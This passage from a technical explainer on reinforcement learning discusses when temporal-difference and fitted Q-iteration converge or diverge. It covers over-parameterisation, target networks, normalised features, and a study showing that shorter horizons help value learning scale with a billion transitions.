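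The condition can fail in a two-state problem. Suppose x₁ has features (1, 0), x₂ has features (2, 1), and the data contain only the transition from x₁ to x₂. With two weights and one recorded transition, the class is over-parameterised, and every fit is exact at x₁. But raising the estimate at x₁ by 1 raises the estimate at x₂ by 2, so the iteration diverges when γ is above one half. Recording x₂'s own transition fixes this. If the data consist of complete episodes, every next state has its own recorded transition. The condition then holds when the targets use the recorded next actions, weighted to correct for the difference between the two policies. For Q-learning, Che and colleagues restrict the maximum to actions that the data include in that state, and prove convergence to the optimal values of the model estimated from the data.

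The general guarantee requires both more features than states and a target network. Baird's example has more features than states, but ordinary TD diverges on it. In Che and colleagues' version with γ = 0.95, the error grows by 12% per update in the long run. With a target network, the error halves about every 180 updates. Residual minimisation takes about 36,000 updates to halve it, and a gradient temporal-difference method about 150,000.

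The theorem covers fixed features, and a network changes its features as it learns. Still, it fits the pattern on Atari. With the standard image size, the largest network in that study had roughly 2.7 million weights, compared with a replay buffer of one million transitions. Plain Q-learning was least stable at that size, and adding a target network and double Q-learning made it far more stable. (A count of weights is only a crude measure of how many targets a network can fit.)

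For on-policy evaluation, Cai, Yang and colleagues prove in *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima* that TD with an over-parameterised network reaches the smallest possible projected Bellman error. Brandfonbrener and Bruna note that such proofs apply to networks that behave almost like linear models during training. Extensions to Q-learning often assume negative drift, a condition that Chen and colleagues consider highly restrictive because it holds only when the discount factor is very small.

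Brandfonbrener and Bruna avoid the near-linear assumption, but they analyse only the average updates with vanishingly small steps. They show that a ReLU network's estimates keep returning to a region whose size is the root-mean-square reward divided by 1 − γ, so they can't spiral outwards forever as in the 1997 example, though this doesn't prove that they converge.

They prove convergence to the true values when the network has at least as many parameters as states and its updates correct errors in different directions at similar enough speeds. How similar the speeds must be depends on how close the transitions are to reversible, meaning that they look the same forwards and backwards in time. Multi-step targets relax the requirement. For example, suppose γ = 0.95, the policy visits all states equally often, and the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix is 0.9. Let κ ≥ 1 be the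 ratio of the fastest speed to the slowest. The condition for multi-step targets allows κ up to 3.7 with ten steps and 216 with twenty. With one step it would require κ below 0.004, which is impossible.

### Bounded outputs and normalised features

A network trained with a classification loss assigns probabilities to a fixed set of value bins, and its estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by those probabilities. Like clipping, this keeps the estimate within a fixed range, so it can't grow without bound, but it can still be wrong.

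Normalisation rescales the features of each state to a common size before the last layer. In the two-state example, both features become 1, and the class then consists of the multiples of (1, 1). This class is complete when the rewards are zero, and fitted iteration converges for every γ below 1. But it can no longer represent true values of 10 and 20.

Normalisation also doesn't guarantee convergence when there are several features. Take three states whose feature vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 20° and 40°. The estimate at the third state is always 1.88 times the estimate at the second, minus the estimate at the first. Suppose the data include only two transitions, one from the first state to itself and one from the second to the third, both with zero reward. Fitted iteration then diverges when γ is above 0.54.

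### A billion transitions

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, asked whether more data and larger networks are enough to learn long tasks from recorded data. They generated up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual amount, for each of four hard tasks with simulated robots, such as moving eight cubes into place and steering a humanoid through a large maze.

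They made the setting as favourable as they could. The programs received exact states instead of images, and the tests left out goals that might require behaviour unlike anything in the data. The same data-collecting scripts had been enough for near-perfect results on versions with fewer objects, which suggests that the data's coverage was good.

None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight-cube task. Performance often levelled off well below the maximum as the data grew. A network of 591 million weights, 35 times the usual size, took eight days to train and improved the results on some tasks without solving them. Changing the learning rate, the speed of target updates, the network architecture or several other settings didn't fix the problem either. In these failures performance levelled off, whereas in the classic examples the estimates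 grew without bound.

Park and colleagues blame the horizon, because errors in bootstrapped targets add up over successive updates. They tested this on a combination lock, a row of states where the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. In a lock with 4,096 states, information passes through about 4,096 updates with one-step targets and 64 with 64-step targets. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total error would be about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets.

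In the experiment, one-step DQN had large Q-value errors and got worse faster than 64-step DQN as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states. Missing transitions did not cause this, since the data covered all one-step or 64-step segments evenly. On the robot tasks, multi-step targets also substantially improved how performance scaled with data. The method that did best overall shortened the horizon for both the value function and the policy.

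Bootstrapping errors can't explain everything, however. One of the four standard methods only imitated the recorded behaviour, and another learned values without temporal-difference updates. Both also failed on the eight cubes. Park and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the policy, which must learn a complicated mapping from states to actions when goals are far away.

The study shows that long horizons can limit value learning even when data are plentiful and varied. It doesn't measure how much data coverage matters, because its design removed the problem of poor coverage. Logged data from real systems are often much narrower. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the mix of policies in such data can matter a great deal, although they used frozen features and only a few million transitions.
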